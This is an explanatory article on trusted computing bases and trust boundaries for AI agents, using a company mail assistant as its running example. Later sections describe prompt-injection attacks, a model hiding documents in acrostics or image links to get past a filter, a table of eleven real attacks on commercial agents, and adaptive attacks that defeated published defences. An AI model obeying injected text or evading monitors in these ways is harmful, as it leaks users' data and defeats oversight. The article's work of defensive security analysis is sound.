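# Trusted Computing Bases and Trust Boundaries in AI System Security

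## What a trusted computing base and a trust boundary are

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of all components in a computer system whose misbehaviour could break the system's security policy, the rules for which actions and information flows the system allows. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parts of the system that the system's owner trusts differently. The TCB concept grew out of US military research in the 1970s on computers that many people shared. Security engineers now apply both ideas to systems built around AI models.

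A company might give its employees a mail assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's internal documents and sends replies. The assistant uses a hosted model, a large language model that another firm runs on its own machines and sells access to over the internet. The company sets one rule, that no internal document may reach an outside address without approval. The TCB for that rule consists of the parts whose failure could break it. Other parts, such as the spelling checker in the drafting window, could fail without breaking the rule, provided they cannot send anything.

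In security, a trusted component is one that others rely on, so its failure can break the security policy. Unlike in everyday speech, "trusted" does not imply that the component has earned confidence. A component that deserves this reliance, based on evidence such as proof, testing or inspection, is called "trustworthy". A mail server with an unpatched vulnerability is trusted if every outgoing message passes through it, but it is not trustworthy. Because each trusted component is a potential point of failure, designers try to have as few as they can.

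### Definitions of the trusted computing base

The term "trusted computing base" was in print by 1979. *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a MITRE Corporation specification for the US Defense Department, defined it as all the access control mechanisms for an operating system. The specification covered only hardware and software, not administrative, physical or personnel measures.

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used "trusted computing base" for the combination of a security kernel and its "trusted processes". The kernel is a core of the operating system that controls all access to data, and trusted processes are programs allowed to break its rules. Rushby's example of a trusted process is a print spooler, the program that queues files for the printer. Military kernels did not let a program cleared to read secret material write to anything less secret.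 The spooler has to run at the highest level so that it can read everybody's print files, while the files keep their owners' levels so that the owners can check on their jobs. Deleting a file after printing counts as writing to a lower level, which the kernel forbids, so designers exempt the spooler from the rule. A proof about the kernel alone then no longer establishes that the system is secure, because the spooler could use its exemption to leak data.

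The best-known definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book and first published in 1983. It defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, across hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The 1985 edition added that a TCB may consist of several components enforcing one unified policy, according to the list of changes in *DoD Standard 5200.28*. Under the definition, the TCB also depends on administrators to enter the right parameters, such as each user's clearance.

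Butler Lampson and colleagues described the TCB more loosely in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security.

The same component can be inside the TCB under one of these definitions and outside it under another. The Orange Book's glossary identifies parts by their protective function, Rushby by their place in a particular design, and Lampson and colleagues by what happens when they fail. Suppose the mail assistant's search tool attaches the label "internal" to each document it returns, and a later check relies on that label. The search tool wasn't built as a protection mechanism, so a reader of the glossary might leave it out. It belongs in the TCB by the test of failure, because a bug that drops the label lets the document through. The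 Department of Defense resolves most of this difference in its commentary by requiring a design in which nothing outside the TCB has to be trusted to maintain protection. The test of failure is also safer for AI systems, because few of their parts began as security mechanisms.

Lampson and colleagues also include small size in their description of a TCB, whereas the Department of Defense allows a TCB to be as large as the entire system but gives such a system a lower rating.

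Under each of these definitions, what belongs in the TCB depends on the security policy. *Security Principles* (Paxson, 2017), a set of Berkeley lecture slides, illustrates this with the Chrome browser. Chrome's designers split the browser into a rendering engine, which processes web pages inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach), and a browser kernel, which handles the user's files. If the goal is that no malicious page can infect local files, the browser kernel is the only part of the browser in the TCB. Keeping the rendering engine out of the TCB is useful because, by the designers' count, 87 of 129 flaws disclosed in three rival browsers over a year would have been in that engine. If the goal is instead that no website can read another website's cookies, the TCB also includes the rendering engine, because the design did not protect one site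 from another once an attacker controlled the engine.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, including some who could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel that considered a malicious user with a legitimate account the main threat. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks each requested action against the policy before it takes effect. In Anderson's terms, "subjects" (users and the programs running for them) make references to "objects" (files, devices and other programs). The monitor looks up each reference in a table with a row for every subject and a column for every object. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading, writing or executing.

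Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

- It must be tamper-proof. A program that can alter the checks can make them approve anything.
- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and open to full verification. Rushby's print spooler is such a program.
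- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and penetration exercises had succeeded against it, so it was not tamper-proof. GCOS III was trusted, in the sense that every user's data depended on it, but it was not trustworthy.

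Anderson observes that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, the system's security remains unknown, because the result depends on how good the team was. Positive evidence of security can come only from examining the mechanism completely, which is why the mechanism has to be small.

Later practice relaxed the requirements somewhat. Nibaldi describes a TCB as an implementation of a reference monitor, but the Department of Defense also applies the term to systems whose checking mechanism is too large or complex to verify fully. According to *DoD Standard 5200.28*, the 1985 edition changed "tamperproof" to "tamper resistant" in its documentation requirements. A system can therefore have a TCB without a reference monitor in Anderson's full sense, as most systems in use today do.

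The concept also depends on Anderson's assumptions that the system has correctly identified every user, that physical security and communications are in order, and that the hardware works. Even a perfect monitor will release a file to an impostor who has logged in as its owner.

### Design principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles that engineers still teach. Four of them directly concern the size and structure of a TCB.

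Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible, for the reason Anderson gave. Nibaldi turns this into a working rule, which is to find all the operations that matter for security and keep everything else out of the TCB.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, with no way to bypass the check. In the mail assistant, a gateway that checks outgoing messages but not calendar invitations fails this requirement, because an invitation can also carry a document to an outside address.

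Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. Paxson teaches it with the example of an ordinary desktop program, which can leak or delete all the user's files and send spam, yet may need only the screen, one folder for downloads and a few kinds of network connection. Cutting permissions limits the damage from a fault and can remove a component from the TCB. For example, a summarising tool that can neither send mail nor influence anything that does cannot break the company's rule.

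Separation of privilege means that a sensitive action needs two independent conditions, as a bank vault may need two keys held by two people. The company's rule already has this form, since a message carrying an internal document requires both a request from the assistant and approval from a person. The rule protects less when the approval depends on the assistant. If the person relies on a summary the assistant wrote, one failure in the assistant can produce both the request and the approval.

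### The layers of an AI system

The mail assistant depends on eight layers. The lowest is the hardware, which consists of processors, memory, the accelerator chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, and their firmware. Whoever controls the hardware can in principle read or alter what runs on it, so some chips can produce attestation, signed evidence of the software they are running. The next layer is the host software, meaning the operating system, the device drivers and the programs that separate customers' work on a shared machine.

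The inference server is the program that loads the model, accepts requests, converts text into tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and returns the model's output. It usually serves many customers at once, so a bug in it can deliver one customer's text to another. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds, are stored as files, and anyone who can replace those files can change how the model behaves.

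The layer above the weights is text. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions. The context is everything the model processes to produce a response: the system prompt, the employee's request, the mail, any documents the search returned, and the results of earlier steps. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, a model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator.

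A language model on its own only produces text. When that text contains a request to search the documents or send a message, the surrounding software runs the corresponding tool and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly. The gateway is a program between the agent and the company's systems. It holds the passwords for the mail server and the document store, and it can check, record or block each call. If the system has a reference monitor, the gateway is the natural place for it. The top layer is the user interface, where employees type requests, read drafts and approve or refuse messages.

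The model's provider runs the four lower layers of the mail assistant, up to and including the weights, and the company runs the four upper ones. In a conventional computer, each layer mostly depends on the ones below it: an application depends on the operating system, which depends on the hardware. That still holds here, but the text layer adds a dependency that the stack does not show. A stranger who controls no layer can send an email that changes which tools the agent calls.

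### The mail assistant's policy and its trust boundaries

The company's rule needs more precise terms before any component can enforce it. "Internal document" has to cover the contents as well as the file, or the assistant could paste a contract into the body of a message without breaking the rule. Rushby found a similar weakness in kernels that protected stored objects but did not control information leaking out by other paths. "Approval" has to mean that an employee with authority over the document confirms the specific message and address, because a one-time general permission would cover messages that nobody has seen. The rule also does not cover the assistant deleting mail or sending false replies, or the provider reading documents that the company sends for processing. Each of those concerns needs its own policy and would have its own TCB.

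The Department of Defense equates the edge of the TCB with what earlier writers called the "security perimeter". Trust boundaries are more numerous (the mail assistant has at least six) because they also run between two components outside the TCB, or between two components inside it that different parties control.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why trust differs on the two sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
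| Outside sender to context | Text and attachments of incoming mail | Anyone who knows the address can write them |
| Document store to context | Search results and internal documents | The contents are confidential, and many employees can edit them |
| Company to model provider | The context going out, the model's output coming back | The company cannot inspect the provider's machines, staff or weights |
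| Model output to gateway | Requests to call tools | The output may reflect a stranger's text, while the gateway holds the passwords |
| Gateway to approving employee | The draft, its recipient and the documents it draws on | The employee has authority to release, but sees only what the interface displays |
| Gateway to outside mail servers | The finished message | The company has no control over the message after this point |

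The rule applies at the last of these lines, but whether it holds depends on what happened at the others. The ACCAT Guard, a 1970s military system that Rushby describes, had much the same form. It passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, while a Security Watch Officer viewed messages going down on a screen and decided whether to release them. The Guard's designers had built it on a kernel that allowed information to flow only upwards, so every release had to go through trusted processes whose purpose was to bypass the kernel. Verifying those processes took far more effort than planned. The mail assistant also has a person checking outgoing messages, but its incoming messages are a risk too. The Guard could let messages go up freely because they could not leak secrets by themselves, whereas a message coming into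 the mail assistant can contain the instructions that start a leak.

Rushby also describes a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. One of its components was too large and complex to verify, and it needed an unencrypted side channel for addressing information. The designers put a small "censor" on that channel to check that the traffic looked like legitimate protocol messages rather than raw user data. The censor reduced the possible leak to an acceptable rate but did not eliminate it. A gateway in front of a language model does a similar job. Engineers can keep the gateway small enough to examine even though the model is too large, but a document reworded to look like an ordinary reply may still get past it.

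## Working out which components a system must trust

A TCB depends on the security policy, as the Chrome example showed, so working one out starts with choosing a policy. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, compared security with legality, which is not absolute because an action can be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States. There is likewise no absolute notion of a secure system, and anyone who trusts a system has to trust it for something in particular.

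In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson shows that a TCB grows as a policy adds requirements. If an office wants its machines to reach the web but no other internet service, and allows no access from outside, the TCB is just the firewall, the device that filters traffic between the office and the internet. If the office also wants no downloaded software to run, the TCB includes the browsers and the settings that disable downloads. Settings belong in the TCB because a correct program with a wrong setting can break a policy as easily as a faulty program can. For a shared Unix machine that protects each user's files, Lampson's list includes the hardware, the operating system's kernel, every program that can write to a system directory, the password file and the permissions on the directories.

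### The worst-behaviour test

A component belongs in the TCB for a policy if the policy could fail when that component behaves as badly as it can and everything else works correctly. The test is the same whether the bad behaviour comes from a bug, a break-in or a dishonest supplier. The result depends on what the component can read, change and send, and on what other components accept from it without checking.

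A component in the TCB stays there even if a guard controls access to it. In Lampson's example, a file's "read" operation changes the data, so the system is insecure even if the guard correctly decides who may read. In the mail assistant, a faulty mail tool could add a hidden recipient after the gateway has correctly approved a message.

Testing components one at a time can miss those that back each other up. Suppose two filters in a row each block unapproved messages. If either fails, the other still blocks them, so testing each filter alone would leave both out of the TCB, even though the policy depends on at least one of them working. The finished list therefore needs a second check, which assumes that everything outside the proposed TCB misbehaves at once and in coordination. If the policy can then fail, the list is missing at least one component.

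Components outside the TCB can still do harm. Lampson and colleagues qualify their 1992 definition by saying that when an untrusted component fails, the system may deny access it should have granted, but must not grant access it should have denied. They call such a system "fail-secure". For example, a mail assistant whose model writes nothing is useless, but it doesn't leak anything. If the company's policy also required replies within a day, the model would be in the TCB for that requirement.

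The same paper describes how to shorten the list. Deciding whether to grant a request may involve searching databases and contacting distant servers, but once that work has produced evidence, a very simple algorithm can check that the evidence justifies access. Only the checking algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the keys then need to be in the TCB. Similarly, the recipient of a digitally signed message can verify who sent it, so the storage and the network that delivered it do not need to be in the TCB.

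### Three properties of the mail assistant

The company might want three things from its mail assistant:

- Secrecy of documents: the contents of internal documents reach nobody outside the company without approval, except that the provider may process them.
- No unauthorised sending: no message leaves unless an employee has confirmed that exact message and its recipient.
- Truth of summaries: when the assistant summarises mail or documents, the summary is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

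The worst-behaviour test gives a different TCB for each.

| Component | Secrecy of documents | No unauthorised sending | Truth of summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's hardware and host software | In | Out | In |
| Inference server | In | Out | In |
| Model weights | Out, if the gateway tracks what the model has read | Out | In |
| System prompt and context | Out, on the same condition | Out | In |
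| Agent software | Out, if it can reach only the gateway | Out, on the same condition | In |
| Document store and its labels | In | Out | In |
| Gateway and the tools behind it | In | In | In |
| Company's own servers and login system | In | In | In |
| User interface | In | In | In |
| Approving employee | In | In | Out |

For secrecy, the provider's machines are in the TCB because they handle the documents in readable form and could copy them anywhere. The weights are less able to leak documents because they cannot open a network connection and can only affect the text that the inference server returns. A malicious model could still get a contract's text past a filter, for example by spelling it out in the first letters of the sentences in a harmless-looking reply.

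The gateway can deal with this without recognising the hidden text, as long as it records which documents the model has read. Once an internal document has entered the context, the gateway treats everything the model writes afterwards as if it contained that document. It shows the employee the list of documents along with the draft, and approval means agreeing to release all of them to that recipient. This causes many more refusals, and it takes the model out of the TCB only if employees base their approval on the list of documents, not on whether the draft looks harmless.

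The user interface is in the TCB for secrecy partly because displaying text can leak data. If the interface automatically loads images from web addresses in a draft, the model can put part of a document into such an address, and loading the image sends that text outside the company before anyone has given approval.

Preventing unauthorised sending does not require trusting the provider. The worst it can do is return a forged request to send something, which an employee would still have to confirm. The document store does not need to be trusted either, because this policy concerns who confirmed a message, not what the message contains. The interface must still be trusted, since it could display one message and pass another to the gateway.

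The truth of summaries is harder to enforce from outside the model. Lampson points out that integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly altered a resource, is not the same as accuracy. The gateway can ensure that the model receives the original mail and that the employee sees exactly what the model wrote, but the summary can still be wrong. An employee who checks it against the mail has little use for the summary, and a second model that does the checking becomes part of the TCB. A simple program can make a narrower check, such as whether every quotation in the summary occurs in the mail. The model is then outside the TCB for the accuracy of quotations, but the program cannot check whether the summary omits something important.

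### TCBs that recent designs declare

Recent papers on securing agents differ on whether the model belongs in the TCB. Much of the difference arises because the papers cover different security properties, and some arises because their lists of trusted components fail the worst-behaviour test.

Several designs leave the model out of the trusted computing base (TCB). *CONTINUITY* (2026) treats any action the model proposes as only data until a deterministic verifier, a program that always gives the same answer for the same input, admits it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) puts five things in the TCB: a parser, an authorisation engine, a component that labels data and checks where it flows, the adapters that connect to tools, and an audit log. None of them may depend on a language model, so that privileged actions stay under control even if an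 attacker has taken over the model completely.

Zhang (2026) also excludes the model's output from the trusted components of *Agent libOS*, a runtime for agents that can change their own tools, but gives a longer and more candid list of what must be trusted. The list includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, the person who approves requests, and any administrator with direct access to the database, who could alter the records. If the operator turns on the graphical interface, its code and all the outside software it depends on must be trusted too.

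Leaving the model out of the trusted components usually means guaranteeing a narrower security property. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, has theorems that hold even when the model components behave adversarially. However, its threat model excludes mix-ups among values that the user typed or endorsed, which it treats as a loss of usefulness. An example would be an assistant picking the wrong one of two addresses that an employee typed.

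A list of trusted components can also omit one that the policy depends on. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places language models, retrieval models, summarisers and classifiers outside the TCB. It also says that some policy decisions, such as whether data is sensitive, can depend on a classifier, with deterministic code enforcing the result. If that classifier marks every confidential contract as public, the deterministic code will follow its rules and release the contracts, so the classifier is part of the TCB for secrecy.

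*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), instead puts the model's weights and system prompt in the TCB, along with the software that runs and isolates tools, the storage for passwords and keys, and the index of the company's own documents. Yet it also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must validate before running it. These statements can both be right for different properties. The survey lists the agent's faithfulness to its intended goals among the things to protect, and protecting that requires trusting the weights and prompt. If the goal is only to keep dangerous commands from running, and a validator reliably catches every such command, the model can stay outside the TCB. The survey defines the TCB by its importance to "system security" in general, which obscures this difference.

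*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents and gives two versions of the system's TCB. The security analysis lists a registry of agent identities, a local kernel, three adapters, a part of the Linux kernel that blocks forbidden operations, and the cryptography. The discussion of limitations adds two classifiers built on language models, one that screens incoming content and one that judges whether an action fits the user's goal. The paper calls their inclusion a limitation because nobody has yet measured how well these classifiers resist attack in this role. It also acknowledges that the whole TCB is large and has not been minimised.

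The longer version passes the test. If the action classifier approved everything, harmful actions could go through, but only within the limits the developer and operator had set for the agent and its tools. Those limits do not depend on the classifier, so the classifier is outside the TCB for the policy that no tool exceeds them.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) shows how the TCB depends on the security property. Its monitor sits at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent, and every file change or network request has to pass through it. The paper separates confinement, which means that nothing gets out unless the monitor releases it, from authorisation, which means that the monitor releases only what it should. For confinement, the TCB is the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine. Authorisation also depends on an "oracle", by default a language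 model, which decides the cases that the written policy leaves open. *KAIROS* assumes that the oracle is honest but not that it is always correct. At worst, the oracle could allow release in every one of those cases, so it is in the TCB for authorisation.

Measurements of KAIROS give an idea of how much useful work is lost by keeping a model out of that decision. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents against prompt injection, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time without a defence. With KAIROS they succeeded 2.7% of the time, and the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks. Without the oracle, the monitor refused everything the written policy did not clearly allow, and the agent completed only 42.7% of those tasks, with no measurable change in the attack rate. But these results cover only the attacks that were tried, and whether the oracle belongs in the TCB depends on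 the worst it could do.

Hempel and colleagues also assume that the model's provider does not collude with the attacker. They need this assumption because the agent sends its context to the provider over a channel they treat as internal. A colluding provider could pass on every document it received, so for secrecy the assumption has the same effect as putting the provider in the TCB. They note that the assumption is unnecessary if the model runs inside the isolated environment. To find the full TCB of a published design, a reader therefore has to check its assumptions as well as its list of trusted components.

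### Dependence and influence

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the TCB differently, as a component or assumption that "cannot be influenced by the attacker". It also argues that an agent's TCB is built on a language model, which behaves unpredictably and which attackers can steer with suitable inputs. By the paper's definition, however, a model that attackers can steer is not in the TCB.

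The definition of Lampson and colleagues avoids this problem because it is based on what security depends on. If the mail assistant relies on the model to ignore malicious instructions, the model is in the TCB, even if a stranger can easily influence it. The definition by influence also includes things that don't matter. It would include the assistant's menu font, because an outsider cannot change it, even though no policy depends on the font.

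"Cannot be influenced by the attacker" makes more sense as a requirement that a TCB should meet, close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. A component belongs to the TCB if the system's security depends on it, and resistance to influence is one of the things that would make it trustworthy. Read this way, Christodorescu and colleagues make a coherent argument that many agents depend on a component that does not meet the requirements for a TCB. Listing only the components that an attacker cannot influence would be a dangerous mistake, because it would omit the weakest ones and make the list look safe.

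### Why the size of a TCB matters

A flaw that an attacker can exploit in any one of the components a policy depends on may be enough to break the policy, so a system can be unsafe even when each component looks quite safe. If each of n components independently has a chance p of containing such a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this is about 9.6% for ten components and about 63% for a hundred.

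If each component in the mail assistant's table has the same 1% chance of a flaw, and the table's conditions hold, the chance of at least one flaw is 3.9% across the four components trusted to prevent unauthorised sending. It is 6.8% across the seven trusted for secrecy and 8.6% across the nine trusted for truthful summaries. The 1% is only illustrative, and is surely too low for a language model or a tired employee. Real components also share dependencies, so their flaws are not independent.

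At these low rates, halving the number of trusted components helps about as much as halving the chance of a flaw in each. Five components with a 1% chance each and ten with a 0.5% chance each both give a 4.9% chance of at least one flaw. Removing a component from the trusted set is often easier than making it less likely to have a flaw, since cutting its permissions can be enough. Smaller components are also less likely to contain a hidden flaw, so counting components understates the benefit of keeping them small.

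The risk is higher for a component that fails at random. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time. An attacker who can try a hundred times, with an independent 1% chance each time, has about a 63% chance of getting through, so a single component of this kind can be as risky as a hundred ordinary ones.

### Bellovin's objection

Bellovin (2015), in *What Must We Trust?*, doubted that the idea of a TCB still works. He argued that computer security had separated a trusted part of the system from an untrusted part for more than fifty years, and that this boundary no longer made sense. The security company Kaspersky had just described malware that hid in the firmware of disk drives, and researchers had also demonstrated attacks on the small computers inside batteries, webcams and USB devices. Bellovin asked how anyone could define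 a TCB without being able to recognise the perimeter of even a single computer.

His other examples are older. Networked workstations depended on a file server for critical files, but people did not regard the server as part of the TCB. The Internet Worm of 1988 and the later viruses in Word documents spread with very little use of privileged code. People could have declared word processors part of the TCB, but Bellovin thought that would have been worse than useless, because they were too large and had no need for privileges. People had to trust the compiler, which turns source code into a running program, although it was far too big to be trustworthy. According to Bellovin, "TCB" had come to mean whatever we have to trust, even if we don't know what it is, and nobody had proposed a satisfactory replacement.

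The worst-behaviour test answers part of this because it does not need a perimeter. A TCB is a list of the things a policy depends on, wherever they are. The list for the mail assistant's secrecy includes machines in another company's data centre and leaves out software on the company's own premises. Signatures, as Lampson and colleagues described them in 1992, can remove both the file server and the disk drive from the list for file integrity. If the workstation verifies each file's signature itself, with a key obtained elsewhere, a malicious disk can withhold a file but cannot pass off an altered one as genuine. This does not help if the disk's firmware can also interfere with the verification program.

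Some of Bellovin's examples support the concept of a TCB. When he writes that the file server should have counted as part of the TCB, he is using the test of dependence to correct the usual list. A word processor that can read all of a user's files and connect to the internet is in the TCB for the secrecy of those files, even if that is unwelcome. The sensible response is to remove permissions until the word processor is no longer in the TCB.

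The objection still holds in two cases. The first is a component the analyst doesn't know about and so cannot test. Someone who has never heard that a disk drive contains a programmable computer will leave it off the list. Designers deal with this by stopping at some level and stating the rest as an assumption, as Hempel and colleagues do when they assume that the host machine is correct. Readers then know where the analysis stops, but not whether the assumption is true. The second case is a component that is too big to examine and whose work nothing simpler can check, such as the compiler for Bellovin or the model for a company that relies on its mail assistant's summaries.

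## Whether the model itself can be trusted to enforce security

Many agents depend on their model to enforce part of the security policy. The operator may write "never send internal documents outside the company" into the system prompt, or pick a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in mail. Either way, the model becomes part of the TCB for secrecy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and two security groups, argues that designers should instead treat the model as untrusted and build the rest of the system so that the policy holds whatever the model does.

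### The argument for an untrusted model

The paper assumes an attacker who controls some of what the agent reads, such as web pages, documents or the results of tools. The attacker does not need to see inside the model or to have broken into the TCB. The argument has three premises:

- Learned behaviour comes with only a statistical guarantee.
- Attackers choose the inputs, and they can try again after a failure.
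- A security boundary has to hold for the worst input an attacker can find, and not just for typical ones.

If all three are true, a model cannot be the only boundary.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee. The model complies with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. The developer can estimate that probability only from the inputs that somebody thought to test.

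Randomness is only a small part of the problem. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one day and a leak the next. Operators can switch the randomness off, but an attacker may still find an input that makes the model misbehave, and that input will then work every time. Cryptography also relies on probabilities, and people sensibly trust it. An attacker who guesses a 128-bit key a billion times a second for a billion years has about a one in ten trillion chance of finding it. Cryptographers can justify such a figure for every attacker with limited computing power, on the stated assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a language model, or even write down exactly which actions it should refuse in which circumstances, which a proof of its security would require.

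Judging a model by its worst input suits policies that a single failure can break, like the rule against leaking documents. It would be too strict for a spam filter, where a few errors do little harm and average performance matters more.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The evidence is that attackers have repeatedly broken similar defences in both image-recognition systems and language models. The main argument holds even if the conjecture is false, because nobody can currently show how a model behaves on its worst input.

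Although its title suggests a stronger claim, the paper objects only to relying on the model alone, and accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences. It also argues that the policy should hold when the model makes a mistake or pursues a goal of its own, not just when an outsider attacks, and that every part of the TCB the model can reach must withstand attacks by the model, as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

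An earlier paper by Christodorescu and colleagues described the model as a central part of a "probabilistic TCB". The 2026 paper, which shares several authors with it, puts the model outside the TCB. The earlier paper describes how companies often build agents, while the 2026 paper describes how they should build them.

### Repeated attempts

A guard that misses 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 through, as the previous section calculated. The chance is 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 300. If each attempt works with a small probability p, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of success. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% therefore only raises the number of attempts to 3,000, and email costs almost nothing to send. The attacker could also send one message to each of 3,000 companies that use the same assistant, instead of sending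 them all to one company, and have the same chance of getting a document from at least one of them.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, but many real attempts are the same trick in different words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks against a small model, and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried attacks that neither copy had seen. At worst, these attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The researchers attribute this to the way a tool keeps rewording a trick once it works, so a larger collection may contain few new ideas. The test was small, though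 the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, covers a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. They sent 5.7 million messages, an average of over 1,200 per person, and 2.8% succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance of success, almost anyone who sent a few hundred would have succeeded, but only 1,179 people did. Some of those who failed probably sent very few messages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that success also depends on the attacker.

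Repeated attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, because attackers learn from refusals. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations averaging about five messages each. Of the single messages, 2.7% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Five independent tries at that rate would succeed about 13% of the time, but the conversations succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the single-message rate was 3.6%, so five independent tries would succeed about 17% of the time, and the conversations succeeded 16.2% of the time. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the success rate fell from 64.9% for single messages to 30.9% for conversations. The two tests used different prompts, so these comparisons are rough, but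 they show that a model's score on single attempts doesn't reliably predict its resistance to persistent attackers.

A company that uses a hosted model has a harder time noticing and blocking an attacker who keeps trying, because the attacker can open an account with the same provider, practise there, and send the company only the message that worked.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its position with eleven attacks that security researchers carried out on commercial agents and AI tools, and matches each attack to the principles the product violated. These include the already familiar principles of least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance of the TCB. They also include "secure information flow", which means that sensitive data cannot reach places the policy forbids, and "human weak link", which means that a design has to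 account for people's mistakes.

| Product or attack | What happened | Principles violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message with a hidden prompt made the assistant collect private data and hide it in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made the coding agent publish its whole file system on the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
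| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | A document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | Injected text made the coding agent edit its own settings file so that it would run the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led the chatbot to produce a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
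| Terminal DiLLMa | Injected text made command-line tools print control codes, which the user's terminal then carried out | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A page on GitHub steered the browsing agent into copying personal data from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin, secrets | A web page made the agent send out passwords and keys through its shell or browser | Least privilege, information flow |
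| Cursor (AgentFlayer) | A malicious support ticket made the code editor leak secrets from the user's machine | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | A prompt hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and leak them through the "ping" command | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page talked an agent into pasting a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

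Secure information flow applies to all eleven attacks, least privilege to six, complete mediation to three, and the other two principles to two each. The paper's written descriptions add least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for the attack on Cursor.

These counts are weak evidence of which principle matters most in general. The authors picked the cases and classified them afterwards, and most of the cases are data thefts, which violate secure information flow almost by definition. Ten of the eleven come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, and the paper lists that blog among its authors' affiliations. Every attack in the sample succeeded, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often models refuse such instructions. The cases date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might refuse the instructions in some of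 them.

The sample does show that text alone was enough to take over products from several leading companies, and that a check outside the model could have stopped the damage even after the model had followed the attacker's instructions. But some of those checks already existed and had gaps. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had wrongly exempted "ping". They could close that gap permanently by changing one list, whereas a model that has learned to refuse one wording may accept another. Other cases are harder. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to produce a reliable least-privilege policy for each new task, so its claim that the principles could have prevented these attacks partly depends on unsolved research.

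### Attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers often test a defence by replaying a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen and tuned for each one. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to propose new ones. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. They set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

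Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

- Spotlighting marks the trusted text in a prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, and adapted attacks over 95% of the time.
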